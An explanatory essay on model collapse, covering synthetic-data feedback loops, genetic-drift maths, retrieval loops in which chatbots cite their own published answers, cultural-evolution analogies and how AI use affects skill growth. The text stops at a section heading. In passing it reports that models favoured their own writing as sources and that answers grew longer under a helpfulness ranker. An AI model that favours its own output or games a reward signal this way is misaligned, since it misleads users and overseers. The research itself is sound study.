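Imagine that 1,000 web pages each recommend a bean variety, and only one page recommends a certain climbing bean. A model learns these frequencies exactly and writes 1,000 new pages by drawing varieties at random. A variety with frequency p is missing from all N draws with probability

(1 − p)^N

If a model has a 0.001 probability of producing a variety on each page, independently of the other pages, the probability that the variety is missing from 1,000 new pages is 0.37. If the next model learns only from those pages, it gives a missing variety a probability of zero, so no later model in the lineage can bring it back.

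The risk of loss depends on the expected number of mentions, pN. If pN is 1, the risk is about 37 per cent, whether there are a thousand pages or a trillion. If pN is 5, the risk is below 1 per cent. A larger corpus would therefore make the climbing bean less likely to be lost, but it would also contain other varieties that appear only once.

Overall diversity falls much more slowly. One way to measure it is the probability H that two random pages recommend different varieties. Pick two of the new pages at random, allowing the same page twice. With probability 1/N they are the same page, so they agree. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old frequencies and differ with probability H. The expected diversity of the new pages is therefore

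H′ = (1 − 1/N)H

Geneticists use essentially the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a finite population. With 1,000 pages per generation, varieties that start on a single page disappear quickly while H barely changes:

| Generations of copying | Single-page varieties lost | Expected fall in H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.5% |
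| 10 | 84% | 1.0% |

If the copying continues for long enough, only one variety remains. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that each variety's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. Reaching that point would take a very long time with a large corpus. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the expected number of generations it takes is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse was approaching.

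Rare words would disappear much sooner than common ones. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a word takes to disappear from a lineage of models is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

### Errors that more text doesn't fix

Real models do more than count words, which adds two sources of error. One is limited capacity. Suppose half the gardeners sow two weeks early and half sow two weeks late, but the model can represent only a single bell curve. Its best fit is centred on the usual week, when nobody sows. The other is imperfect training, which may not find the best weights even when the model has enough capacity. Shumailov and colleagues point out that either error can occur with unlimited data, and that either can add false content as well as remove true content.

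Sampling settings can narrow the text much faster than chance does. In the earlier example of five comparisons for time, the model gave the river a probability of 50 per cent. If each model in a lineage wrote at a temperature of 0.5 and the next learned the frequencies in that text exactly, the river's share would rise to 77 per cent, then 97 per cent, then 99.9 per cent. A top-p cut-off would remove the rarest comparisons in the first generation, however much text the model wrote. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) links such cuts to a loss of skills and of the usual gains from more training data.

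### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* the following year. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data and often varies very little.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, and Wikipedia text. The model read each 64-token passage and wrote the next 64 tokens, and its successor trained on these continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. Nine generations later, the model continued the same passage by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

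The average results were less dramatic. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the models' error on real text rose at first, then settled about 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. Some of the narrowing probably came from beam search rather than from sampling error.

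Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found similar problems in image models. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. When models trained only on earlier models' images, quality and diversity fell. Adding the same real images to every generation's training data slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With enough new real images in each generation, quality and diversity remained stable.

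They also tested what happens when a model favours its most typical images, which usually look better. A lineage trained on handwritten digits without this preference produced illegible ones by the tenth generation. The preference kept the digits legible but left the lineage with little more than one way of writing each digit. Checking only the quality of individual images would not have revealed this loss.

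### Keeping the original data

Both of these early papers studied lineages in which model output replaced at least some of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a set of very simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of the same size, and they trained a new model from scratch either on that set alone or on all the sets so far.

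The error on the original kind of story rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed the same or fell when new stories were added to them. More data did not explain the difference, because models still got worse when they trained on an equally large set of only synthetic stories.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with linear regression, in which each model estimates a straight-line relationship from noisy data. If every generation uses only the newest data, each adds a fresh error of the same size, so the nth model's expected squared error is n times the first model's. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total. Its effect on the estimate shrinks by a factor of n and its effect on the squared error by n², so the total is

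1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Model in the lineage | Newest output only | Growing amount of synthetic data only | Original data and all later output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth model, the original data make up only 1 per cent of the total, but they still limit the error. Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. The stories are a weaker guide to real training, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" set and simple stories contain little of the rare knowledge that a series of models would lose first.

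Accumulation doesn't prevent collapse in every mathematical setting. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that further technical conditions must hold, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that a lineage needs more human data than earlier work implied.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model has a stable source of data. Collapse becomes a risk when errors can circulate and build up.

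Using several models may slow that build-up. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* divided Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then trained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average over the ten rounds, while sixteen started badly and improved. Larger models and datasets made the single model's decline worse. These models differed only in which random portion of the text they received, so the experiment is weak evidence about companies whose models already share much of their training data.

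### Harm from a small share of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They found that as little as 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their simplest case also uses linear regression, and with plenty of data the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More examples shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, so the error can't fall below p²c².

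How much this floor matters depends on its size. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 50 per cent gives a floor of 0.25, which is a serious limit. A share of 1 per cent gives a floor of 0.0001, and the first term falls to that level only when there are 10,000 examples for every quantity the model has to estimate. The floor also depends on the assumption that the synthetic data stay equally wrong however much of them there is. If better models or better filtering reduce c², the floor drops.

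Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on short stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the models' improvement. The researchers expected the slowdown to end in a plateau, but did not report reaching one.

The two regression results are compatible. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, the error stays bounded as synthetic data accumulate, but it never falls below the first model's error. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition.

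### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which fall into three groups:

| What gets worse | What researchers count as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | It rises sharply; it rises at all; it grows without limit |
| Range of content | Variety shrinks towards zero; whole categories disappear or merge; rare content disappears; invented content appears |
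| Value of more data | Extra data no longer bring the usual improvement |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with images of faces, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

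Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers should give more weight to studies in which data accumulate, datasets grow and quality improves, as happens at AI companies. On that basis, they predict that average error will not rise catastrophically. They also predict that some rare content will disappear, though they don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer helped lead the accumulation experiments, so he is not an independent judge of them, but the criticism of studies that discard all real data is fair.

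### How developers use synthetic data in 2026

Developers may make synthetic data by asking a model to rewrite a web page more clearly, or by having it solve programming problems and keeping the solutions that pass a test. Some try to make the data varied from the start. NVIDIA, for example, has used synthetic personas based on real population statistics to train its Nemotron models, according to material cited in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes the company's tool for generating synthetic data.

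The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continuing to use real human data as the standard protection against collapse. It also warns that taking synthetic text from only a few sources makes the resulting model more fragile.

The effect of training on synthetic text depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that mixing natural text with rephrased web text brought substantial benefits, with no sign of decline at foreseeable scales. Text that a model wrote in the style of a textbook often made the trained model worse, even when most of the data were natural. This is probably because a rephrased page still takes its content from a person, while a model writing a textbook has to supply the content itself. The study covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show what happens when the resulting model writes the next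 dataset.

Filtering helps only if it selects for the right thing. A programming test adds information that the model didn't have, because it shows whether the code works. A filter that keeps text because it looks plausible can lose information by removing whatever is unusual. In experiments by Le with simple word-counting models, one filter of this kind left about 2 per cent of the rare words after twelve generations, compared with about 20 per cent without a filter.

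Frontier models have kept improving since late 2022, even as chatbot text has spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the prediction that such text would soon make new models useless. It is weaker evidence against the loss of rare content, because better methods, more computing power and better data could all raise average performance while some knowledge disappeared.

### Whether averages can hide the loss

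A model's overall accuracy can rise even as it loses the ability to answer questions about rare subjects. Suppose 99 per cent of the questions people ask a model are about common bean varieties and 1 per cent are about rare ones. If accuracy on the common varieties rises from 80 to 85 per cent while accuracy on the rare ones falls from 40 per cent to zero, overall accuracy still rises from 79.6 to 84.2 per cent.

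*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* provides some direct evidence of this pattern, finding that the range of word sequences shrank even where synthetic data improved the trained models. The study is the closest match to what companies do, but a missing word sequence is not necessarily a missing fact, since the model may express the fact in other words.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues provide a clearer example of lost content. When their image models trained on accumulated pictures of celebrities, the new faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. This shows that accumulation can fail to protect rare details. The average error also rose slightly, so the result doesn't show that the average can improve while rare details disappear. Dilution might explain the loss. The original pictures remain in the dataset,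 but if the models rarely draw glasses, people with glasses make up a smaller share of it each time generated pictures are added.

Wright and colleagues found that several newer language models made more varied factual claims than their predecessors, which would be surprising if retraining were already destroying rare knowledge quickly. But they compared finished models, so gains from better training could have hidden losses from synthetic text. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one with model-written web pages and one without, and ask both about the same rare facts. This would be expensive at the scale of a frontier model and would require a reliable way to tell which pages a model wrote.

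### A loop that needs no retraining

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If someone publishes a chatbot's answer, the chatbot may find that page the next time someone asks. Its output can therefore become its input as soon as a search engine lists the page, without any change to the model.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the pages it received. The model then expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, which became available in the next round. The researchers tried three designs:

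- In "Replace All", new articles replaced every page in each round.
- In "Replace One", one new article replaced one original page in each round.
- In "Search", each new article joined a pool that kept all the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

Some questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in a city. Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. Others asked for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand. These counted as collapsed when another model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed at the start and end of the simulations with GPT-5.2 Chat:

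| Design | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Across all models and designs, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6 per cent) ended in collapse. In a control run without the new articles, answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling.

In the first ten answers to a question about the best streamers on Twitch, some people appeared every time and others only once or twice. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers survived, much as chance decides which bean varieties survive repeated sampling.

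Replacing a single page with a model's article had a surprisingly large effect. After it, 22.8 per cent of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7 per cent when the model's articles replaced every page. The models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9 per cent of the time. They cited original pages 9.4 per cent of the time when a detector classified the page as AI-generated and 7.4 per cent when it classified the page as human-written.

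The articles often answered the question more directly than the original pages, but this explains only part of the gap. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited their own 38.2 per cent of the time and the originals 13.3 per cent. Druck and Smith suggest that models are biased towards their own writing, though they couldn't tell whether style or content was responsible.

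The simulations probably exaggerate how fast collapse would happen on the real web. They included no new human-written articles, and two of the designs guaranteed that the model would read its own work. Even in the Search design, every new article answered the question that the model would face next. Commercial systems may also remove near-duplicates from their search results. The study measured whether answers agreed, not whether they got worse. Its authors work for Graphite Growth, a company with a tool that tracks chatbots' answers to prompts, so they have some commercial interest in the subject.

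Still, the conditions for such a loop already exist. By the detector's estimate, 42.7 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 were AI-generated, up from 38.9 per cent in January. Nobody knows how many of those pages came from ChatGPT's own answers.

The damage from this loop should be easier to undo than damage from retraining, because the model hasn't changed. If it stopped retrieving the repetitive articles, its answers should become varied again, as long as varied pages still existed. The repetitive articles could be difficult to find, though. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the ten best films, then write the article without further help. An AI detector would correctly classify the text as human, even though ChatGPT chose the films.

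## Whether cultural evolution theory predicts what happens to retrained models

A lineage of models resembles a chain of people passing on what they have learned. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024), who study human culture, drew this comparison in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a letter to *Nature*. One of them, Griffiths, had helped to prove that chains of learners can converge to the learners' prior.

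The comparison is most useful if it predicts something about models that sampling statistics would not. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training lineages of real models. Some predictions were very accurate, while others failed or have simpler explanations.

### Rare words and drift

Genetic drift, in which rare variants disappear by chance, is the easiest idea to apply to retrained models. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compared the loss of diversity in language models to drift. Le later tested whether drift could predict how many rare words a lineage of models keeps.

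The main experiment used trigram models, which predict each word mostly from the two before it. They learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks per generation. Le counted the different rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) in each generation's training text, as a share of the number in the first. The prediction came from drawing words at random according to the previous generation's word counts and adding the same amount of new human text. Le did not fit any of its numbers to the results. After twelve generations, the Darwin lineages had these scores:

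| Human text in each generation | Rare words kept | Drift prediction | Rare words in the human text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The largest error in any generation, for either book, was 0.028. This is impressive, but neural networks are a harder test, because a trigram model is little more than a table of counts. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that a lineage of models that only count single words follows drift exactly.

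OPT-125m, the small model from the first language experiments on collapse, kept more of its rare words than drift predicted when it trained only on its own output. After ten generations the share was 0.59, compared with a predicted 0.33. Every generation started again from the original pretrained weights, which probably let the model produce words that had disappeared from the training text. When 30 per cent of the training text was human-written, the prediction was within 0.01 of the level at which the lineage settled.

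In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that trained networks can lose diversity more slowly or faster than drift predicts. Two networks that generate sequences lost it more slowly because they gave some probability to items that were not in their training data. An image model favoured its most common images and lost diversity faster, going from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one in fifteen generations.

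Population genetics also makes a less obvious prediction, that diversity depends on the number of real examples in each generation and not on their share. Suppose a model learns from m real examples and a much larger number of synthetic ones. If it copies their frequencies exactly, the probability that two random items differ settles at this fraction of its value in the real data:

2m / (2m + 1)

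One real example per generation keeps two-thirds of this diversity and ten keep 95 per cent, however much synthetic text there is. But ten real pages do little to preserve a bean variety that only one page in a thousand recommends, because they have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Real data also protect only the subjects they cover. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten kept 7 per cent.

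### Imperfect copies and outdated copies

Drift describes what a lineage loses when the facts stay the same. Le adds facts that change, an idea from the anthropologist Alan Rogers's work on when copying pays. Let q be the share of facts of some kind that a model knows, such as which bean varieties resist the local diseases. The share that the next model knows is

q′ = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q

- φ is the probability that new human text supplies a fact.
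- σ is the probability that a fact survives copying from the previous model's text.
- u is the probability that the fact has changed since the previous generation.

A model therefore contains a fact if people have just written about it. Otherwise, it contains the fact only if the previous model contained it and passed it on, and the fact is still true. After many generations, q settles at φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

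Suppose φ is 0.3. The lineage ends up with 81 per cent of the facts if copying preserves 90 per cent of them and nothing changes, or if copying is perfect but 10 per cent of facts change in each generation. Imperfect copying leaves the other 19 per cent missing, whereas changing facts leave the model with outdated answers, which a gardener may find harder to notice than gaps.

To test the equation, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and wrote text about them from templates such as "X lives in Y". Each training set mentioned the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times and the 1,000 least prominent about once each. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u.

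Le then trained lineages of OPT-125m for ten generations, three for each combination of settings. In restarted lineages, every generation began from the original pretrained weights. In inherited lineages, it began from the previous generation's weights. With 30 per cent human text, the models gave these answers when asked where people lived:

| People who move per generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: correct | Inherited: outdated |
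|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on current human text got 52 to 55 per cent right, however often people moved. Models with inherited weights retained information from several generations of text. This helped them do better than models trained on human text alone when nobody moved, but left them with many old addresses when people moved often.

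Le estimated φ and σ from the restarted lineages in which nobody moved, then used them to predict the rest. For the 1,800 less prominent people, the predicted share of correct answers was off by about 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and the predicted share of outdated answers by 1.5 to 2.5 points. The result for outdated answers is less impressive than it sounds, because they made up at most 10 per cent of the restarted lineages' answers in any setting.

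The equation failed in two cases. For the 200 most prominent people, accuracy hardly fell when nobody moved, so Le could not estimate φ and σ separately, and some predictions were off by as much as 70 points. The equation also described inherited lineages poorly because it assumes that text carries facts from one model to the next with fixed reliability. In those lineages, inherited weights carry facts directly, and new text can overwrite them.

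Inheriting weights does not always help, even when the training data stay the same. Le also trained lineages on 20,700 abstracts of computational linguistics papers, all written after OPT-125m was pretrained. Lineages that inherited weights became worse than restarted ones at predicting rare words, and were still getting worse after ten generations. Replacing all the abstracts with newer ones in each generation made little difference, probably because new papers add words without making the older papers false.

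Neither design closely matches a company that trains each generation from scratch, as OpenAI does. Its new models don't inherit weights from earlier ones, so they depend more on the training text. But the company can keep its archive of human text, and Le's trigram lineages lost almost no rare words when they kept all their earlier data.

### Five predictions about language

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* which parts of language disappear and in what order. Their most important prediction comes from Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), who argued in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* that a language's structure reflects pressure both to be simple enough to learn and to express many different meanings. With only the pressure to be simple, a language could end up using one word for everything.

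Guo and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023, for ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next began from the original base model and learned from those passages. The researchers ran every condition five times. They also classified their predictions by whether other theories of collapse would make them:

| Prediction | Result for LLaMA-2-7B without filtering | Specific to iterated learning, according to the paper |
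|---|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear first, along a curve that matches human data | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its diversity and the most common quarter kept 88% | Partly |
| Irregular forms become regular | Regular forms rose from 62% to 87% in a set of English verbs | No |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before basic ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 | Partly |
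| Compositional structure rises, then falls | The score went from 0.41 to 0.47, then to 0.31 | Yes |
| The range of words narrows | The vocabulary shrank from 28,412 to 14,209 words | No |

Compositional structure means that sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "Ann sold a cow to Tom" and "The farmer lent a spade to his neighbour" describe similar events in the same grammatical pattern. The score is the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form, which was 0.43 for human text.

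All five predictions came true for both models, but some are weak tests of the theory. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, tend to be rare as well. Across 50 constructions, frequency correlated at 0.73 with how long a construction lasted, so drift could explain much of the order in which they disappeared. The models also wrote at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p cut-off of 95 per cent, which on their own remove rare content.

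The paper's main evidence that word use narrowed is the Zipf exponent, which describes how quickly frequency falls from common words to rare ones. The exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82. On its own, that drop would mean the text used its words more evenly, so the halved vocabulary is better evidence of narrowing.

Guo and colleagues treat the rise and fall in compositional structure as the critical test because, they say, ordinary collapse predicts only a decline. But in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) had already shown that a model retrained on its own predictions can improve for a few rounds and then get worse. Each round restricts the model to simpler solutions, which at first reduces overfitting (learning accidental details of the data) and later removes useful detail. Their proof covers a much simpler kind of learner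 and measures accuracy, not compositional structure, but it suggests that a rise followed by a fall can be explained without a theory of communication.

The early rise might also come from cleaning up messy text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started some lineages with artificial text that had completely regular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. They conclude that clean-up can't explain the early rise, but this rise was only a third as large as the one with ordinary text. It was also small compared with the differences between runs, since the five unfiltered runs on ordinary text ended with scores from 0.29 to 0.33. Clean-up may well explain most of the early rise with ordinary text.

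The filtering experiment is more convincing. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether it kept its meaning when summarised. Keeping the top-scoring 70 per cent of passages sustained the structure, with a final score of 0.48. Keeping a random 70 per cent gave 0.33, almost the same as the 0.31 without a filter. With a judge from a different model family, the score was 0.47.

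This fits the idea that the need to communicate preserves structure. However, the researchers did not compare this filter with one for another kind of quality, so they can't tell whether usefulness to a reader made the difference. The larger judge may also have contributed knowledge that the smaller models lacked.

### When a lineage exaggerates its biases

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, extend the theorem about convergence to a prior to cover learners who each act on the hypothesis they consider most probable. They argue that the chain then settles on a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior. If gardeners gave late sowing a 70 per cent chance of being better, all of them would end up believing in it, rather than the 70 per cent that the original theorem predicts. But not every such chain settles on one hypothesis. When recommendations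 were 90 per cent reliable, gardeners who always chose the more probable belief ended up evenly split.

Ren and colleagues tested the idea with a puzzle in which some objects turn on a light. Each model saw a few examples, inferred a rule and wrote new examples for the next. The models passed on knowledge only through prompts, with no retraining. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which biased the models towards rules in which the screen was off. When the examples gave only weak evidence for another rule, the bias prevailed in five of six versions of the prompt.

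Checking the rules against the original examples reduced errors but not the bias. Across four models, rules from unchecked chains explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 when an outside program reported mistakes. The bias remained at least as common because the original examples fitted the rule whether the screen was off or not, so the check could not detect it.

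A similar bias grew when the researchers repeatedly trained LLaMA-2-7B on its own answers, with another model ranking them for helpfulness. The answers became longer each round. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this, and the answers remained helpful.

Biases can grow even when a lineage of retrained models avoids collapse. Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2's text became increasingly right-leaning over repeated training, even when the training method reduced collapse. Different sets of neurons seemed to be responsible for the bias and the collapse. Keeping old data may therefore preserve rare content without limiting a model's political slant.

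### Filters as ways of copying

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Le compares the ways they filter this text to the strategies people use to decide what to copy. Keeping the text to which a model assigns the highest probability is like conformist copying, because it favours what is already common. Keeping the text that scores best on a task is like payoff-biased copying. Checking text against the world and replacing it if it is wrong is like critical social learning.

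The conformist filter badly damaged OPT-125m. After ten generations, lineages that kept the most probable half of their text retained 5% of their rare words, compared with 57% for lineages that kept a random half. Their writing had also become very repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940. A small transformer that Le trained from scratch also did worse with this filter than with a random one.

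Trigram models did not follow the pattern. Keeping their most likely text preserved 24% of the rare words in the Darwin lineages, slightly more than the 20% preserved by keeping a random half. Le suggests that transformers rank whole passages more sharply. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them, but the models became worse at predicting human text than with no filter, because the rare words came with many errors.

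Le did not test the other two strategies. Riis argues on theoretical grounds that selecting for correctness, quality or novelty can preserve patterns longer than the few words a model uses as context. If people publish whatever resembles existing text, those longer patterns disappear. The proofs cover models that count short sequences of words, so they support the distinction between filters but don't show how large the effect would be in a modern language model.

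### How far the correspondence goes

Le equates the loss of rare words with the loss of skills in Henrich's account of small populations, but the two processes differ. Henrich's learners copy the most skilled person and sometimes surpass them, whereas in a trigram lineage no word is better than another and no copy improves on the original. Rare words disappear by chance, which Henrich considered a rival explanation for the loss of tools in Tasmania. Le's equation also has no term for discovery, so it can predict how a lineage loses knowledge but not how it gains knowledge.

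| Idea from cultural evolution | Counterpart in retraining | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Random loss of rare variants | Training on a finite sample of model text | Measured in word-counting models; broken when OPT-125m trained only on its own text |
| Newcomers who bring back lost variants | New human text | Measured |
| Copies that go out of date | Answers that used to be true | Measured for less prominent facts in restarted lineages; broken for the most prominent |
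| Individual memory | Inherited weights | Measured in the invented world; broken on real abstracts |
| Chains that exaggerate a shared bias | Model preferences that grow with each generation | Growth measured; the final resting point argued |
| Communication that preserves structure | Filtering by usefulness | Benefit of the filter measured; communication as the cause argued |
| Conformist copying | Keeping the likeliest text | Measured in two transformers; broken in trigram models |
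| Payoff-biased copying | Keeping the text that scores best on a task | Argued |
| Critical social learning | Checking text against the world | Measured in a small puzzle; argued for retraining |
| Loss of skill in small populations | Loss of rare words | Broken, because no learner copies the best or improves on it |

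## What copying through AI does to the growth of skill

In Henrich's model, skill grows because a few learners surpass the person they copied. Zhong and colleagues ask what happens to this growth when people learn with AI. They distinguish between using AI as a complement, where it advises and the person produces the work, and as a substitute, where it produces most of the work. For example, a gardener might ask a chatbot to comment on a planting plan (complement) or to write the plan (substitute).

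### Smaller errors and a smaller spread

Without AI, skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln N) per generation, where α is the typical copying error, β the spread of results and N the number of learners. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces α by a proportion r_α and β by a proportion r_β. The change per generation is then

−α(1 − r_α) + β(1 − r_β)(0.577 + ln N)

Smaller errors speed up growth and a smaller spread slows it down. Comparing the two expressions shows that AI slows growth when the spread lost outweighs the error saved:

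β r_β(0.577 + ln N) > α r_α

In their main comparison, they assume that a complement reduces error by 20 per cent and spread by 5 per cent, while a substitute reduces both by 50 per cent. Applying these figures to the bean growers with α = 7 and β = 1 gives the following changes in kilos per generation. The table is only an illustration, since the bean growers are invented.

| Learners | No AI | AI as complement | AI as substitute |
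|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −0.68 | −0.91 |
| 1,000 | +0.49 | +1.51 | +0.24 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +3.70 | +1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.39 | +8.07 | +3.70 |

With 1,000 learners, the complement reduces error by 1.40 kilos but loses 0.37 kilos through the smaller spread. The substitute reduces error by 3.50 kilos but loses 3.74, so growth slows.

This substitute halves both error and spread, so skill changes half as fast, growing more slowly in a large population and declining more slowly in a small one. The number of learners needed for growth remains 616. Each learner still has a 1 in 1,100 chance of beating the gardener they copied, but those who succeed do so by half as much. The complement raises that chance to about 1 in 360 and lowers the number of learners needed for growth to about 204.

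The substitute does more harm in a large population because the loss from reduced spread grows with ln N, while the gain from reduced error does not. Among a million learners, some would have had extraordinary harvests, and the substitute makes those harvests smaller. Zhong and colleagues also found a larger effect in larger populations in their simulations. They write at one point in their supplement that a larger population leaves more room for substitutes because it can tolerate losing more variation, but their own inequality implies the opposite. The complement reduces spread so little that it would slow the bean growers' progress only if there were more than about 800 billion of them.

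Substitutes do the most damage in fields with a lot of spread to lose, such as creative writing. In advanced mathematics, a reduction in error can outweigh the loss of spread.

### Why people choose the substitute

Suppose three districts each have 1,000 learners and a best gardener who harvests 40 kilos. In the next generation, the average harvest is 36.8 kilos in the district that uses AI as a substitute, 34.9 in the one that uses it as a complement and 33.6 in the one without AI. But the complement district's top gardeners are better than the substitute district's, and the following generation copies them. By the third generation, the complement district's average is 38.0 kilos, compared with 37.3 in the substitute district.

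The crossover took longer in Zhong and colleagues' simulations, in which only 10 per cent of people used AI at the start and the rest took it up gradually. Populations that began with complement users overtook those that began with substitute users after 18 generations.

If all three kinds of learner live in the same district, they all copy the same top gardener, and the substitute users' smaller errors give them the best average harvest in every generation. An exceptional harvest by a complement user helps everybody in the next generation, including people whose own way of learning makes their best harvests less impressive. This is much like the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described for writers.

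To study how each use spreads, Zhong and colleagues had people compare themselves with someone chosen at random. People were more likely to copy the other person's use of AI the more skilled that person was. In a well-mixed population, both uses of AI beat no AI, and the substitute beat the complement. The substitute took over under all the learning parameters tested, though at different speeds.

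### Keeping groups apart

A use of AI that loses within a group can still spread if groups that adopt it do better than others, a process called group selection. To test this, Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10 per cent complement users and one with 10 per cent substitute users. People learned skills only from their own group, but they could adopt a use of AI from people in other groups.

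In 100 runs at each setting, complements spread through the population only when people made more than about 90 per cent of their comparisons within their own group. With weaker boundaries, complement use sometimes rose for a while before substitutes displaced it. Strong boundaries gave the complement group time to build up its lead before substitutes arrived, and the other groups then copied it.

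The 100-run comparison is a better guide than a separate example that shows complements winning at 85 per cent. That example is based on a single run, and its printed settings reduce error equally for both uses, which would give substitute users no initial advantage.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep some boundaries between groups and that developers should train more specialised models. Such boundaries would be hard to maintain, because people would have to take nine out of ten of their cues about AI from their own group while companies advertise the same chatbots to everyone. Boundaries also reduce the number of people who learn from each other, which slows the growth of skill in Henrich's model.

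### How far to trust the model
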